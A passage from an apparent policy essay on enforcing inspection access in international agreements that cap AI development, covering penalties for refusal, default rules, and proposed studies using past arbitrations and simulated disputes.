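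Possible responses to a refusal include creating a panel to interpret the agreement and shifting the burden of proof to the party that refused. The Indus court did not shift the burden, and tested Pakistan's claims even though India said nothing. Shifting it would be fair only where managed access gave the refusing party a safe way to let inspectors in.

Penalizing refusal also makes a refusal more informative. As an invented example, suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating. Without a penalty, 90% of cheaters refuse, but so do 40% of innocent states, because they have secrets to protect. A refusal then raises A's estimate only to 36%. With a penalty, 80% of cheaters still refuse, but only 5% of innocent states do. A refusal then raises A's estimate to 80%, even though A has not seen inside the building.

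Finally, a default rule can allow A to respond when B refuses. Without one, if B locks the gate, A has to argue that this is a serious breach before it can fairly suspend any of its own duties, and B will argue the opposite. A default rule makes the certified refusal sufficient grounds. The response should be limited and easy to reverse, such as halting chip sales or suspending B's access to A's sites. If the rule let A ignore the cap, both states would soon be racing, and B's later offer to admit inspectors would be worth little.

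A government that expects a decisive advantage from its model may accept any of these consequences of refusing. In that case, a default rule only helps the other side learn sooner that the government won't cooperate.

### How to tell whether deadlines change behaviour

Appointments would be the easiest thing to study. Governments should be more likely to name their own arbitrators when a refusal can't stop the case. A researcher could test this by comparing all arbitrations between states since 1945, separating treaties that let a party block a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, as the 1947 peace treaties did, from treaties with a default rule for appointments. Treaty wording isn't the only factor, since India took part in one Indus arbitration and boycotted the next under the same treaty. Drafters may also add default rules precisely where they expect refusals, and the comparison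 would need to account for that.

Access matters more, and a study could test whether penalties that return automatically help secure it by looking at when parties concede. If the penalties are effective, most disputes should end shortly before the deadline, and the penalties should seldom take effect. The study would have to count the inspectors admitted, because the Cairo agreement would qualify as a success if signed promises were enough.

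Too few treaties contain such penalties for a statistical comparison, so some of the evidence would have to come from simulated disputes. Officials could play B, with or without an automatic penalty, and some would be told secretly that they were cheating. If 40% of the accused opened the site without the penalty and 70% did with it, about 42 games of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results for the cheating players would matter most. If the penalty persuaded only innocent players to open their sites, a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating, but A would still need another way to stop the run.
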